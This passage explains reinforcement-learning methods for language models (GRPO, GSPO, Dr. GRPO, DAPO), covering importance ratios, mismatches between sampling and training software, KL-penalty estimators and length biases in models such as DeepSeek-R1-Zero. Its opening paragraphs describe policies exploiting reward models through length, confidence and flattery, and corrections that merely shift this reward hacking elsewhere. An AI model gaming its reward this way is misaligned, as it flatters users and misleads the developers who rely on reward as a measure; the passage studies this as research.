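One explanation is that a reward model responds to several superficial features, such as length, confidence and flattery. When a penalty discourages one of them, the policy can still gain reward through the others. A simpler mechanism may also contribute. Phrases that express doubt take up tokens, so a model trained to be brief may drop them.

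Lamparth and colleagues prove that no test on a fixed set of responses can always distinguish a successful correction from one that has moved the problem elsewhere, even if the tester knows the true reward of every response. To tell the two apart, a tester has to examine what the newly trained policy writes and track several features together. Lamparth and colleagues reviewed 30 published corrections, and none was reported with enough evidence to do this.

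Their experiment added a term to the reward, whereas Dr. GRPO removes a divisor from the update, so the experiment does not show that Dr. GRPO makes models overconfident. Automatic checks of maths answers also don't reward sounding confident. But the benchmarks used to compare averaging methods mainly measured accuracy and length, so they could have missed a change in expressed confidence.

### Ratios for tokens, rewards for responses

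The ratio $w_{i,t}$ matters after the first update. Generating responses is slow, so developers often sample a large batch and split it into several parts, with one update for each. By the later updates, the policy differs from the one that generated the responses. Importance weighting corrects for this by giving more weight to responses that the current policy is more likely to produce than the earlier policy was.

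Strictly, the correct weight for a response is its probability under the current policy divided by its probability under the old one. This equals the product of the same ratio computed for each token, which is very unstable. If each token in a 1,000-token response has become 1% more likely, the product is about 21,000. GRPO avoids the product by applying each token's ratio only to that token.

*Group Sequence Policy Optimization* (Zheng, Liu and colleagues, 2025) argues that GRPO's token-level importance ratios do not correct for the change in policy. Importance weighting relies on averaging over many samples from the same distribution, but GRPO has only one sampled token for each context. The paper argues that the ratios therefore mostly add noise, which builds up over long responses and can make training collapse. Its principle is that "the unit of optimization objective should match the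 unit of reward".

Their algorithm, GSPO, gives the whole response one ratio:

$$s_i = \left(\frac{\pi_\theta(y_i \mid x)}{\pi_{\theta_{\text{old}}}(y_i \mid x)}\right)^{1/|y_i|}$$

In the example, $s_i$ is 1.01. GSPO also clips whole responses, with much tighter limits than GRPO applies to tokens. In the GSPO experiments, the upper limit was 1.0004, compared with 1.27 for GRPO, so GSPO would drop this response from the update if its advantage were positive. Because of the $1/|y_i|$ power, $s_i$ is not the correct importance weight either. Zheng, Liu and colleagues include the power to keep the ratio stable across responses of different lengths.

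"Group Sequence Policy Optimization" compares GSPO with GRPO on a version of Qwen3-30B-A3B-Base, with four updates per batch. With the same compute, GSPO reached higher training accuracy and did better on maths and programming benchmarks, even though clipping removed about a hundred times as many tokens from its updates as from GRPO's.

That model is a mixture of experts, which activates only some of its components, called experts, for each token. After a single update, about 10% of the experts activated for the same response had changed, causing large swings in the token ratios. GRPO trained normally only with routing replay, which reuses the old choice of experts, while GSPO did not need it.

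*Group-Relative REINFORCE Is Secretly an Off-Policy Algorithm* (2025) later trained the same kind of model with and without GSPO's ratio as a weight, keeping GSPO's clipping of whole responses in both cases. The learning curves mostly overlapped, so GSPO's benefit probably comes from ignoring responses whose probability has changed too much rather than from weighting the rest more accurately.

*HISPO* (2026) points out that GSPO cannot distinguish between parts of a chain of reasoning, because it treats the whole response as one unit. If the probability of one sentence has changed a lot, GSPO can discard thousands of tokens whose probabilities have hardly changed.

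### When token ratios are accurate enough

Five months after GSPO, a team that included several of its creators defended token-level ratios. Zheng, Lin and colleagues write each token's ratio as $1 + \delta_t$. The ratio for the whole response is then

$$\prod_t (1+\delta_t) \approx 1 + \sum_t \delta_t$$

when the changes are small. The gradient of the right side is the one that token-level training uses, so training on tokens approximately maximises the reward for whole responses.

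The approximation is accurate only near the old policy. If every token in a 1,000-token response becomes 0.01% more likely, the exact ratio is 1.105 and the approximation gives 1.1. If every token becomes 1% more likely, the exact ratio is about 21,000 and the approximation gives 11.

They tested this on a 30-billion-parameter mixture-of-experts model, using hundreds of thousands of GPU hours across all their experiments. With one update per batch, plain token-level training was the most stable method and scored highest. With several updates per batch, training collapsed early unless it used both clipping and routing replay.

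These results weaken the case for the general principle behind GSPO, since a token-level objective worked well with a reward for the whole response. How far the policy has moved since it generated the responses matters more. GSPO may still be the easier choice for a developer who wants many updates from each batch, because it avoids routing replay.

### Different probabilities from different software

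Even with one update per batch, the ratio may not equal 1, because the sampling program, which generates responses, and the training program, which calculates updates, do the arithmetic slightly differently and so assign different probabilities to the same token. The stalled training runs described earlier had this fault. The correction is to multiply each token's update by the token's probability in the training program divided by its probability in the sampling program.

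When Zheng, Lin and colleagues left out this correction, training collapsed quickly. They had made the gap larger than usual by running the sampling program at lower numerical precision, so leaving out the correction may do less damage where the gap is smaller.

Nohara and colleagues, by contrast, found that the correction was not enough. Two runs that used it with BF16, a 16-bit number format, failed. Switching to FP16, which stores numbers more precisely but covers a smaller range, made training stable without the correction. On another model, making 16 updates per batch instead of one also widened the gap between the two programs, and its benchmark scores fell.

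In a mixture of experts, the two programs may also choose different experts. *Stabilizing MoE Reinforcement Learning by Aligning Training and Inference Routers* (2025) makes the training program reuse the sampling program's choices. Zheng, Lin and colleagues found that this narrowed the gap but did not improve scores when they made one update per batch. They think the drawback is that training then improves a slightly different model from the deployed one, which chooses its own experts. The technique helped when they made several updates per batch.

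### Estimating the KL penalty

The KL penalty can also change the objective by accident. Software cannot compare the policy with the reference model on every possible response, so it estimates the penalty from sampled tokens. Let $\rho = \pi_{\text{ref}}/\pi$ be the reference model's probability of a sampled token divided by the policy's. Both $-\log\rho$ and $\rho - 1 - \log\rho$ average to the correct KL divergence, and GRPO normally uses the second because it is never negative.

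A correct average does not guarantee a correct gradient. If software differentiates $-\log\rho$ directly, the gradient averages to zero and the penalty has no systematic effect. If it differentiates the second formula, the average gradient is

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi}\big[(1-\rho)\,\nabla\log\pi\big] = -\,\mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\text{ref}}}\big[\nabla\log\pi\big]$$

which belongs to the reverse KL penalty described earlier, the version that punishes a policy much more heavily for losing a method. A developer can get the intended gradient by subtracting $-\log\rho$ from the reward, multiplied by the penalty's weight, and treating the result as an ordinary score.

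Many developers who train against automatic checks avoid the issue by dropping the penalty. The DAPO team reasoned that a model has to move far from its starting point to learn to write long chains of reasoning. Liu and colleagues add that a reward model can become less accurate as the policy changes, while an automatic check does not. The choice of estimator matters more in RLHF, where developers usually keep the penalty.

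### Effects in released models

Collapsed runs are mainly a problem for developers, who can see the reward fall or the text turn to gibberish and then discard the run or restart it from the beginning. Zheng, Lin and colleagues also found that stable runs reached similar peak scores whether they made one update per batch or several. A deployer may therefore never notice that an earlier attempt failed.

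Biases from the two divisors can more easily end up in a released model because reward keeps rising even when these biases are present. The main algorithms differ in which of the divisors they use.

| Algorithm | Divides by the response's own length | Divides by the standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO | Yes | Yes |
| DAPO | No | Yes |
| Dr. GRPO | No | No |
| GSPO | Yes | Yes |

Alibaba used GSPO to train released Qwen3 models, so both divisors have affected a product. Zheng, Liu and colleagues do not report testing how those models would have differed without the divisors.

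The best-known possible case is DeepSeek-R1-Zero, an openly released model that DeepSeek trained with GRPO. Its responses grew steadily longer during training, and many researchers took this as a sign that it was learning to reason and check its own work. Liu and colleagues argue that GRPO's length bias may also have contributed. They found that DeepSeek-V3-Base, the model R1-Zero was trained from, already wrote phrases such as "wait" and "Aha" before any reinforcement learning. R1-Zero reflected on its work more often, but its answers were not necessarily more accurate when it did.

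None of this shows how much of the extra length came from the formula. Longer reasoning helps on some problems, and Dr. GRPO's responses also grew while its reward was rising. To measure the bias in R1-Zero, someone would have to train DeepSeek-V3-Base again with a constant divisor and compare the lengths of the new model's wrong answers with those of R1-Zero's.
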